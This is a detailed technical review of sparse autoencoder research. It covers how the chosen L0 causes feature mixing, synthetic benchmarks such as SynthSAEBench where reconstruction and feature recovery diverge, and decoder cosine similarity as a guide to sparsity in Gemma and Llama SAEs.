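The smallest experiment uses five features at right angles to one another in 20 dimensions. Each is active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, f₀, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with each other. If 0.4 is the correlation between the features' on-off patterns, f₁ is active on 64% of the inputs that contain f₀ and on 24% of the rest.

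Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with five latents, using BatchTopK because it allows a fractional L0. With L0 at 2, the SAE learned all five features perfectly. They then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary, so any change had to come from the loss, not from an unlucky starting point. Training moved the SAE away from that dictionary. The latents for f₁ to f₄ each picked up a positive component of f₀, but no component of one another's features.

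The wrong dictionary probably reaches a lower loss because a latent for f₁ that also contains some f₀ reconstructs part of f₀ without using another latent. This lowers the error on the many inputs that contain both features but raises it on inputs that contain only f₁. When L0 is too low to give every active feature its own latent, the total decrease is larger than the total increase.

When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlation negative, the four latents picked up a negative component of f₀ instead. The mixing grew with the strength of the correlation, whether positive or negative, and there was none at zero correlation. It also grew as L0 fell from the correct value of 2 to 1.7. Below 1.7, or about 15% too low, the latents hardly resembled the true features.

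Negative mixing could be widespread in language models because most topics rarely occur together. The paper suggests that a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter".

### Fifty features, eleven of them active

The larger model has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them. The most common feature has a firing probability of 0.345 and the rarest 0.05, with the rest evenly spaced in between. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the true L0 as 11. (The printed probabilities add up to only 9.9, a difference the paper does not explain.)

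An SAE with 50 latents and an L0 of 11 learned every feature. When the L0 was 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for the most common features were the worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the SAE with an L0 of 5 to a correct SAE, which they built by hand from the true features and also limited to five active latents on average. On 100,000 new inputs, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, lower than the correct SAE's 4.88.

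The correct dictionary's error comes from the features it leaves out. On an average input, it omits about six of the eleven active features, and these are the weakest, contributing about 0.8 each. Because its directions are perpendicular and have length 1, keeping the largest coefficients gives the lowest error that dictionary can reach with the same number of latents. The trained SAE has a lower error only because its directions differ from the correct ones.

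Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lower error at a given L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso drew this plot for the trained SAEs and for the correct dictionary. The correct dictionary had the higher error at every L0 below 11, so a researcher using the plot there would reject a training method that recovers the true features in favour of one that mixes them. *SAEBench* treats a good trade-off on this plot as necessary for a good SAE, but it isn't necessary in this model when L0 is too low.

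The plot does contain some information about the true L0 in this case. Because the toy data have no noise, the error of the correct dictionary falls by roughly 0.8 for each additional latent and is close to zero at 11. The curve of the trained SAEs should end at the same point, since they learn the same dictionary there, but it falls more gradually as it nears that point. The scaling results of Gao and colleagues suggest that the error on real activations does not drop to zero at any practical L0, so a researcher would have to find a gradual bend in a curve whose minimum is unknown.

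### When L0 is too high

At an L0 of 18, the SAE again mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct. Above the true L0, the correct dictionary reconstructs these noiseless inputs perfectly, so, unlike when too few latents are active, no wrong dictionary can reach a lower error. Some wrong dictionaries can match it, however, because the additional latents allow other exact codes, like those for the "Canada" activation, so the loss cannot rule them out.

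This difference also appeared when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed L0 during training. They moved it steadily to 11 over the first 25,000 steps and kept it there for the last 5,000. SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 ended with the correct features, while those that started at 2 still had many wrong ones.

The paper's explanation is that training at low L0 leads the SAE to a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves, and that the SAE stays there after L0 rises. This is plausible, but 5,000 steps is a short time to recover, and the experiment does not show whether longer training would have helped. Either way, when the right L0 is unknown, it is safer to start above it and decrease L0 during training.

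### The two-feature theorem

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that mixing features can lower reconstruction loss. Their first theorem concerns two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, and an SAE with two latents, only one of which can fire at a time. The SAE has no biases and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding.

In their example, both features have strength 1. Feature f₁ is active alone with probability 0.4, both features are active with probability 0.4, and neither is active on the remaining inputs. The true L0 is therefore 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.2. The theorem keeps the second latent at f₂ and points the first along αf₁ + (1 − α)f₂, rescaled to length 1. The expected squared error is

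0.4 · [ (1 − α)² + (1 − 2α)² ] / [ α² + (1 − α)² ].

The first term in the numerator comes from inputs with f₁ alone, and the second from inputs with both features. At α = 1, the latents match the features and the error is 0.40, because the SAE misses one feature whenever both are active. At α = 0.6, the case worked out in the paper, the error is 0.154, slightly above the minimum of about 0.153 at α ≈ 0.62.

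The theorem's family of solutions leaves out a better one, in which the first latent points along f₁ and the second along f₁ + f₂. The first latent reconstructs without error the inputs that contain only f₁, and the second does the same for inputs that contain both features. The table adds this solution, which is not in the paper, and one in which the first latent tilts only slightly.

| First latent | Second latent | Error on f₁ alone | Error on both | Expected error |
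|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | f₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| f₁ + 0.1·f₂ | f₂ | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.325 |
| f₁ + 0.62·f₂ | f₂ | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.153 |
| f₁ | f₁ + f₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, one latent is active on 80% of inputs and none on the rest, so an average of 0.8 latents are active per input, although the true L0 is 1.2. A researcher who saw a perfect reconstruction and counted active latents would underestimate the number of active features by a third.

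Adding a sparsity penalty doesn't help. In this example f₂ never occurs without f₁, so it is nested within f₁, as "Paris" is within "France". *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a proof that, for two nested features, the best dictionary under the sparse coding objective has one direction for the broader feature and one for the two features combined, as in the last row of the table.

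The two dictionaries also differ in the normalized loss of Deng and colleagues. Further arithmetic on the example, with λ = 0.1 and the best possible coefficients, gives a sparse coding objective of 0.117 for the correct dictionary and 0.095 for the one with the combined direction. The corresponding normalized losses are 1.54 and 1.02. Non-empty inputs contain 1.5 features on average, so the correct dictionary would give nearly the right count. Choosing the dictionary with the lower objective was safe for "Canada", but here it would lead a researcher to conclude that only one feature is active at a time.

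In the extreme case, f₁ would never occur alone either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together. It is also debatable whether such a pair should count as two features.

### Why independent features did not mix

The second theorem extends the result to any number of perpendicular features and to a TopK SAE with any k. If some inputs have more than k active features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. In the second row of the table, tilting the first latent slightly towards f₂ lowers the expected error by about 0.079 on inputs with both features and raises it by only 0.004 on inputs with f₁ alone. For a small tilt ε, the decrease is proportional to ε and the increase to ε², so a small enough tilt always lowers the total expected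 error.

For an ordinary TopK SAE, this condition can hold even when k equals the true L0, because the true L0 is an average. With five independent features, each active on 40% of inputs, the true L0 is 2, but about a third of inputs have three or more active features. A TopK SAE with k = 2 can't activate enough latents for those inputs, while BatchTopK can activate more on them and fewer on others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their results to apply to TopK SAEs too, but they did not test any.

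The theorem requires only that features sometimes occur together, which independent features also do. It therefore seems to contradict the five-feature experiment, where uncorrelated features did not mix. It also can't explain negative mixing. The slope of the error at the correct dictionary is

−2 · P · E[mᵢmⱼ],

where P is the probability that latent *i* fires while feature *j* is active without its latent, and the last factor is the average product of the two features' strengths on those inputs. The paper attributes negative mixing to a negative value of this average, but all strengths are positive.

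The decoder bias, a constant vector that an SAE adds to every reconstruction, probably explains both. The theorem leaves it out. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two independent features, active on 25% and 20% of inputs. The latent matched the more common feature, and the bias pointed along the other one with a length of 0.2, that feature's average strength.

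With a bias, the calculation changes as follows (this step is not in either paper). Let *b* be the amount of feature *j* in the bias. On inputs where latent *i* fires with coefficient cᵢ and latent *j* is silent, adding a small amount ε of feature *j* to latent *i* changes the squared error by about

−2ε · cᵢ · (mⱼ − b).

The best *b* is the average strength of feature *j* over all inputs where latent *j* is inactive. If the features are positively correlated, feature *j* tends to be stronger than *b* when latent *i* fires, so a positive ε lowers the error. If they are negatively correlated, feature *j* tends to be weaker than *b*, so a negative ε lowers the error. If they are independent, its average strength is still *b*, so mixing doesn't help. The independent case relies on BatchTopK's threshold, which hardly depends on which other features an input contains. With ordinary TopK, whether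 a latent is among the k kept depends on the other active features, so even independent features might mix.

So the problem found in these experiments comes from correlation combined with too few latents. Either one alone did no harm.

### Dictionaries with too few latents

An SAE can also have too few latents because its dictionary is too small. Chanin and colleagues call the resulting mixing of features feature hedging. When the second of their two features was active only alongside the first, the SAE's single latent contained both, with the second feature's component about a quarter as large as the first's. When the positive correlation was weaker, the latent mixed the features at an L1 penalty of 0.001 but not at 0.1. A latent that contains some of the second feature also fires when that feature occurs alone, which adds more to the loss when the penalty is strong. A stronger penalty did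 not help with negatively correlated features, because a negative component doesn't make the latent fire more often.

With two latents, the SAE learned both features perfectly under the weaker positive correlation and under the negative one, even at the low penalty. A sufficiently large dictionary can therefore recover correlated features, but the example of nested features shows that it doesn't always.

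Language model SAEs probably have too few latents. To look for hedging in them, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new latents represented, they should lose those parts. The old latents changed more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. On Gemma 2 2B, the effect was much larger in small dictionaries but still present at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested.

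The right L0 also depends on dictionary size. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data. To keep the error low, such an SAE should represent the 25 most common features, of which 7.6 are active on average. The latents were cleanest when L0 was close to 7.6, though they still contained some of the features the dictionary had no room for. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the similarity between the dictionary's directions to find the right L0, and this method also gave 7.6.

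Even a method that found the best L0 for this dictionary would undercount the active features, giving 7.6 when 11 are active. Correcting the estimate would require knowing how many features the dictionary leaves out and how often they occur. Training larger dictionaries until the best L0 stops rising may not solve this, because a dictionary can also be too large.

### Dictionaries with too many latents

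Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* that a sparsity penalty rewards SAEs for learning common combinations of features. Suppose an SAE has three latents, and the data have two common features and a rare one. The SAE might use one latent for each common feature alone and the third for both together. Then only one latent has to be active, instead of two, when the common features occur together, but the rare feature has no latent. An SAE with more latents could represent the rare feature, but it could also use the extra latents for more combinations, such as the two common features in different proportions.

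*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) considers two features that are either on or off, with probabilities p_A and p_B of being on. Separate latents for the two features have an L0 of p_A + p_B. Adding a third latent for the combination lowers this to p_A + p_B − p_AB, where p_AB is the probability that both are on, without changing the reconstruction. In the theorem's example, p_A is 0.8 and both p_B and p_AB are 0.4, so L0 falls from 1.2 to 0.8. L0 falls whenever the features sometimes occur together, even if they are uncorrelated.

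The five-feature model has 31 possible combinations of active features. If all strengths were equal, a dictionary with 31 latents could give each combination its own direction. No input would then need more than one active latent, even though the true L0 is 2. Gao and colleagues noted that a dictionary of unlimited size could do the same for real activations. It would have the best possible score on a plot of L0 against error, whatever the true L0.

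Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore propose to choose SAEs by description length, the number of bits needed to send someone the code for an activation. If D is the number of latents and B the number of bits per coefficient, this is at most about

L0 · (B + log₂ D).

Larger dictionaries need more bits to say which latents are active. For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and B = 7, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. A dictionary with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens would have an L0 of 1, but naming the entry would take about 2,000 bits. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies by B instead of adding it.)

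This rules out the most extreme dictionaries, but it does not necessarily identify the true features. If two features occur together often enough, giving their combination its own latent also shortens the description. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that the method compares SAEs with nearly the same reconstruction error, so it can't select the L0 for a dictionary of fixed size.

### The limits of small orthogonal models

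The toy models are deliberately easy. Their features are single directions, mostly at right angles, and there is no noise. This makes the failures at low L0 more convincing, since real activations are unlikely to be more favourable. An SAE with the right L0 does recover 50 perpendicular features, but this is weak evidence that one would succeed on a language model, where features outnumber dimensions.

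Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made some of the features overlap to test this. In the five-feature model, they used an L0 of 1.9 because 1.8 damaged the SAE too much, and the correlated features mixed in the same way as before. They also put the 50 features into 40 dimensions. The similarity between dictionary directions was still lowest at roughly the true L0, but 1.25 features per dimension is mild overlap. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that language model activations, unlike typical synthetic problems, lead to dictionaries with many similar directions, and that this causes several kinds of SAE to fail.

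A larger experiment by Plascencia used data with 256 features in 64 dimensions and ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. Across 200 training runs with different settings, the SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly. None recovered the full dictionary, and none had a latent that met the criterion for a merged pair, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. In one setting without nesting, an average input had about eight active features but activated about 123 of the 256 latents, though the latent count includes extremely small coefficients. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training procedure also produced no recovery and no merging.

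The two-feature proof describes the best possible dictionary, which these SAEs did not reach. So small models may not predict what kind of error a trained SAE makes, or whether its count is too high or too low. However, the penalties in this experiment were weak. The strongest corresponds to λ = 0.02 in the notation of Deng and colleagues, about a tenth of the value their rule gives for features of this strength. The weak penalties could explain part of the excess, although the match to the true features was already worse at the strongest penalty than at the next lower one. Plascencia also did not test SAEs with a direct limit on L0, the type that recovered all 50 features in the orthogonal model.

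## Synthetic tests where reconstruction and feature recovery come apart

With the right L0, an SAE recovered all 50 perpendicular features in the orthogonal model. Two studies from February 2026 tested SAEs on thousands of overlapping features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues found that several SAE types explained about 70% of the variance but recovered few of the true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added correlation and hierarchy among the features, and the SAE type with the lowest reconstruction error was poor at recovering them.

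### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Earlier synthetic tests typically had about two features per dimension. Korznikov and colleagues used 32, to match the ratio of latents to dimensions in typical language model SAEs. Their 3,200 features were random directions in 100 dimensions, switched on independently, with an average of 20 active per input and strengths near 1. Their SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data.

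The synthetic tests compared TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. Matryoshka training requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest. In one version of the data, each feature fired on 0.625% of inputs. In the other, frequencies were spread evenly on a log scale from about 0.0003% to 6.3% of inputs, to imitate the many rare features in real models.

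| SAE type | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three types that failed still explained about 67% of the variance. With uneven frequencies, all four types explained about 71%, although TopK recovered roughly five times as many features as the others. A researcher could not have detected this difference from the reconstruction error alone.

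With uneven frequencies, the SAEs learned almost only the most common features. The features that fire on at least about 3% of inputs make up the top 7 to 9%. When all frequencies were equal, no feature fired nearly that often, which probably explains why BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs found almost no features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents for each input, which leaves less room for alternative codes, but they did not test this explanation.

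When feature frequencies are uneven, an SAE can miss most features and still recover many of those active on a given input. If TopK recovered the most common 43% of features, it covered almost 99% of all firings. If the weaker SAEs recovered the most common 7 to 9%, they covered 50 to 60% of firings, so they may have had the right direction for about half of the active features on a typical input.

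### Why 67% is easy to reach

A rough calculation (not in the paper) shows how little an explained variance of 67% means on these data. Take 3,200 random directions that have nothing to do with the true features. For each activation, choose the 20 directions with the largest dot products and make their coefficients proportional to those dot products. In 100 dimensions, the squared cosine similarity between the activation and the chosen directions averages about 0.078, so the 20 values sum to S ≈ 1.57. The parts of the directions that point along the activation add up, while the remaining parts point in random directions and mostly don't. With the best overall scale, the explained share is about

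S / (S + 1 − 0.078) ≈ 63%.

The same simple encoder with the true directions would explain roughly 70% of the variance. It is limited by interference, which with 20 active features is typically √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 on an inactive direction, compared with a true strength of about 1. There are so many inactive directions that only about 7 of the 20 directions it picks would belong to active features. A trained encoder could do better, but the calculation suggests that knowing the true features adds only a few percentage points of explained variance here. It also suggests that an SAE can have nearly all the right directions, as TopK did, and still activate many of the wrong ones on a given input.

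### Random baselines on language models

Nobody can check recovery on real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE performs when part of it stays random. They trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens. The table gives their results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. Probing accuracy measures how well a single latent detects a concept such as sentiment, where chance is 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

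| Version | Restriction | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | none | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | directions keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to random starting points | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | directions stay random | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | encoder directions stay random | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

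A language model also described what each latent responds to, then used the description to predict when the latent fires. Its predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that an SAE can score well on these measures without having learned meaningful features.

The claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Reconstruction therefore separated trained SAEs from partly random ones most consistently. The differences that were not significant may still be real, because each version had only three training runs.

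The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it seems. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature. But a latent can turn towards a feature while keeping a similarity of 0.8 to its own starting point. Its similarity to the feature can then reach √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which limits similarity to the feature to about 0.31, explained variance fell to 69.1%.

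The frozen decoder is a cleaner control. Its directions, sampled from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations, explained 57.0% of the variance, while uniformly random directions explained 43.0%. This supports the earlier concern that the readings for token embeddings could partly reflect the overall shape of the data.

TopK lost its advantage on Gemma, where its frozen versions also performed almost as well as the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded on the synthetic data only because the setup was simple.

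### The data in SynthSAEBench

The features in the *Sanity Checks* data fire independently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wanted data closer to a language model, and a standard set on which researchers could compare SAE types. Their main dataset in *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and these properties:

- Frequencies follow a power law, from 40% of inputs for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest.
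- Average strengths fall from 5 for the most common features to 4 for the rarest.
- A hierarchy of 128 trees contains 10,880 of the features. A feature in a tree can fire only when its parent does, and at most one child of each parent fires at a time.
- The features' firing is also randomly correlated. The settings imply typical correlations of only about ±0.05 before the hierarchy takes effect.
- The directions are nearly random. The closest neighbour of a typical direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with it.

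The procedure draws a vector from a correlated normal distribution and switches on each feature whose entry exceeds that feature's threshold. Unlike Conjecture's procedure, this makes the firing itself correlated. The true L0 of 34 results from all these settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not choose it.

They gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents because they expect language model SAEs to have fewer latents than there are features. An L0 of 25, about a quarter below the true L0, seemed to suit most of the SAEs. A researcher who found the best L0 for the dictionary would underestimate the number of active features, as with the 25-latent SAE in the orthogonal model.

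### Recovery scores by SAE type

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured recovery as the highest average cosine similarity they could get by pairing each latent with a different true feature. They also used the F1 score to measure how well a latent's firing predicts that of its closest feature. F1 combines precision, the share of the latent's firings that occur when the feature fires, with recall, the share of the feature's firings that occur when the latent fires.

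Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, explained the most variance but had poor recovery and F1 scores. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations poorly but had the best recovery and F1 scores. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs fell between these two and performed similarly to each other. This pattern persisted when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, frequencies, spread of strengths and depth of the hierarchy, except that ordinary L1 SAEs had the best recovery when strengths varied widely.

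Matryoshka had the best F1 of any type, about 0.88. Simple classifiers that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contain enough information to do better.

Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision. This affects counts of active features, because recall divided by precision equals the number of times a latent fires divided by the number of times its feature does. Latents fire too rarely at a low L0 and too often at a high L0. At some L0, missed and false firings cancel on average, but finding it requires knowing how often the features fire.

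Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAE types on these data and got a different ranking. They scored recovery the same way Conjecture did.

| SAE type | Explained variance, L0 = 20 | Recovery, L0 = 20 | Explained variance, L0 = 100 | Recovery, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 89.7% | 0.64 | 94.7% | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 84.4% | 0.44 | 88.9% | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 79.9% | 0.32 | 89.1% | 0.49 |
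| Matryoshka | 77.3% | 0.31 | 84.0% | 0.38 |

In this test, Matryoshka SAEs have the lowest recovery, and explained variance ranks the four SAE types almost exactly as recovery does. Differences in training may explain part of the disagreement. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso modified the auxiliary loss of their Matryoshka SAEs to revive more dead latents, which improved the SAEs' scores, whereas Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their own test. The two groups also scored recovery differently, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include plain TopK. How well the loss indicates recovery therefore depends on which SAEs a researcher compares and how they were trained.

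In the table, recovery was better for every type at an L0 of 100, about three times the true value, than at an L0 of 20. This also makes it harder to identify the true L0. A setting that makes a latent fire too often can apparently improve the latent's direction.

### How matching pursuit fits the overlap between features

An ordinary SAE encoder computes all its coefficients at once. A matching pursuit SAE chooses k latents one at a time, much like the greedy procedure of Deng and colleagues, so each step can correct errors left by the previous ones.

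To find out how matching pursuit SAEs reach such a low error, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more and are harder to tell apart, so every other SAE type explained less of the variance, as expected. Matching pursuit SAEs explained more, but their recovery and F1 scores fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that these SAEs use chance overlaps between directions to lower the error without learning the features.

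Geometry makes this plausible. The best of 4,096 random directions captures about 5% of the squared length of a random vector in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536 dimensions. With fewer dimensions, each step can therefore remove more of the remaining activation, whether or not the chosen direction represents a feature. An ordinary encoder benefits less because two overlapping latents may both respond to the same part of the activation without adjusting for each other.

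Deng and colleagues' procedure could also reach a low normalized loss by fitting overlaps, which might help explain why their readings stopped rising when many features were active. Their stopping rule limits the problem somewhat because it rejects small coefficients, but nobody has tested the procedure on data like these.

### Why Matryoshka SAEs can recover more with a higher error

The Matryoshka SAEs had nested dictionaries of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. Training minimizes the sum of all four reconstruction errors, so the first 128 latents have to give a reasonable reconstruction on their own, the first 512 a better one, and so on. This encourages the SAE to put common, general features in the smaller dictionaries.

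This should help most with hierarchies, because it discourages absorption. If a latent for "dog" is among the first 128 latents and "poodle" is not, the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct poodles without the specific latent, so "dog" should fire on them too. The full dictionary has a higher error as a result, because the early latents are trained for four reconstructions rather than only the largest one. SAEs with a higher error can therefore be closer to the true features, at least on data with a strong hierarchy.

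### How closely the data resemble a language model

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support their data by pointing to four patterns that researchers had already seen in language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of latent quality despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching pursuit SAEs do the opposite.
- SAE latents detect concepts less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.
- Raising L0 trades precision for recall.

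The activations also have about the same average length as those in one layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model with 768 dimensions.

These similarities are encouraging, but all four patterns concern how SAEs perform, and quite different data could produce the same patterns. The Matryoshka pattern also did not appear when Korznikov and colleagues trained the SAEs, so it depends on more than the data.

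Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that every feature is a single direction and that the activations contain only features and a constant offset. Real activations may also contain noise or nonlinear error. The synthetic directions are also unrelated to meaning, whereas a language model might give "poodle" and "dog" similar directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how deep their hierarchy is.

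They argue that this much overlap is realistic because a billion random directions in roughly 2,000 dimensions would overlap about as much. But interference also depends on how many features are active at once. By the same estimate as before, 34 active features in 768 dimensions give a typical interference of about 0.21 times a feature's strength, less than half the level in the *Sanity Checks* data. Deciding which is closer to a language model would require knowing the model's true L0, which is what researchers hope to estimate.

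SAEs fail even on data that satisfy the linear representation hypothesis by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, rather than the hypothesis, which some researchers blame for SAE failures. The experiment shows that SAEs can fail even when all features are linear, but not how much of their error on real activations comes from the SAEs and their training.

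### What the benchmark audit found

If reconstruction error is unreliable, researchers could choose SAEs by other tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) examines six tests from *SAEBench*. Chanin could compare the scores with the ground truth for three of them, using 35 SAEs trained on the *SynthSAEBench* data (five types at seven values of L0 each). These SAEs had recovery scores from 0.56 to 0.79.

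Probing was the most reliable of the three tests. Its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.87 with recovery when the target was a combination of features that the dictionary had room for and the classifier could use 16 latents. The other two tests, which switch off selected latents, did badly. At the standard setting of ten latents, Targeted Probe Perturbation had a correlation of −0.03 with recovery. Spurious Correlation Removal had a correlation of 0.65 at that setting, but an artificial SAE with perfect features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, the correlation for Spurious Correlation Removal was −0.64.

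Chanin also scrambled the decoder directions of a Gemma SAE, which should ruin its reconstructions. Probing accuracy stayed at 0.86 and the interpretability score at 0.79, because both tests depend only on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. This weakens part of the argument from frozen decoders, since an SAE with a frozen decoder can still train its encoder. The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for these tests, and on Gemma it had the lowest probing accuracy in the comparison above.

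In the audit, Chanin tracked SAEs through training on Gemma 2 2B, and reconstruction error separated them more clearly and varied less between checkpoints than any other test. This makes it useful for detecting small differences between SAEs, but the matching pursuit results show that the SAE with the lower error does not necessarily have better features.

A measure that works on one synthetic dataset may fail on another that differs only in how often or how strongly the features fire. In the audit, Chanin repeated the comparison on variants of the data with rarer features, more frequent features or more variable strengths. The correlation between Spurious Correlation Removal, at its standard setting, and feature recovery ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each variant had only one set of tasks and a small group of SAEs, so chance may account for some of the difference.

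## The search for the right sparsity in Gemma and Llama

A count of active latents is only useful if the SAE has the right L0, and reconstruction error can't identify that value because a wrong dictionary can have lower error than the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore looked for a sign of the right L0 in the directions the SAE learns. They tested their measure on toy data and then on two small open language models, Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b.

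### How similar the dictionary's directions are

The measure is the decoder pairwise cosine similarity. For a dictionary with h directions d₁, …, d_h, it is

c = 2/(h(h − 1)) · Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|,

where the sum covers every pair of directions once. Coherence is the largest of these similarities, while c is their average. Computing it requires only the dictionary, without activations or labels.

Mixing raises c because latents that contain part of the same feature become more alike. Suppose two latents represent perpendicular features but also contain amounts γᵢ and γⱼ of a third feature. If their directions have length 1, their cosine similarity is γᵢγⱼ instead of 0. In the five-feature toy model, f₀ leaked into the latents for the other four features. If each of those latents contains 0.2 of f₀, the six pairs among them each have a similarity of 0.04, and each latent has a similarity of 0.2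 to the latent for f₀. The average over all ten pairs rises from 0 to 0.104. Negative mixing gives the same result because c uses absolute values.

The measure can therefore reveal errors that don't affect the loss. In the earlier example of two nested features, a dictionary with the directions f₁ and f₁ + f₂ reconstructed every input perfectly, but those directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0 for the correct directions.

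In the 50-feature toy model, c was lowest at the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that c rises when several latents contain part of the same additional feature, provided all the true features are perpendicular. This does not prove that c is always lowest at the true L0. If related features have similar directions in a network, even the correct dictionary has a raised c, and a wrong one could have a lower c.

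Small amounts of mixing are also hard to detect in a large dictionary. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017. By a rough calculation (not in the paper), c would rise only to 0.018 if every latent contained 0.1 of one common feature, but to 0.040 if every latent contained 0.2. If each of 32,768 latents had a similarity of 0.3 to 100 related latents, c would rise by less than 0.001, so c mainly detects features that are mixed into a large share of the latents.

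### The sweeps over L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma and layer 7 of Llama. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, and repeated the training three times at each L0. They then compared c with performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which Kantamneni and co-authors assembled to test how well a few latents can detect a labelled concept.

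In both models, c rose sharply at low L0. The curve bent at an L0 of about 200, just before this rise, and probing performance also peaked there. A second set of SAEs, trained on a billion tokens from layer 12 of Gemma, gave a similar result.

| Model and layer | SAE type | Where c was lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1b, layer 7 | BatchTopK | at a clear minimum |
| Gemma-2-2b, layer 5 | BatchTopK | within a long, shallow region |
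| Gemma-2-2b, layer 12 | BatchTopK | about 200 |
| Gemma-2-2b, layer 12 | JumpReLU | about 250–300 |

Many published SAEs have a much lower L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso collected L0 values for SAEs on Neuronpedia, a public platform for exploring SAEs, and found that most were below 100. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0 and therefore mix features.

Because some of the curves are so flat, they consider c more reliable for ruling out a clearly wrong L0, especially one that is too low, than for finding the best one. The match between c and probing is also imperfect at high L0. They recommend using both where possible, and think the case for c is strongest for models of biology or chemistry, where researchers may have no labelled probing tasks.

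The choice of the bend is another weakness. The toy experiments support using the minimum of c, but on layer 5 of Gemma the minimum lies somewhere in the flat region. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso choose the bend because probing peaks there, so the two signals agree partly because of that choice. A stronger test would apply the same rule to new models before looking at the probing results.

### One L0 for latents with different needs

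The best L0 may also differ between latents. To examine this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso computed the dot products between the dictionary's directions and Gemma's activations at layer 12. A latent that represents one feature should have a dot product near zero with most activations, while one that mixes many features should have larger positive and negative dot products.

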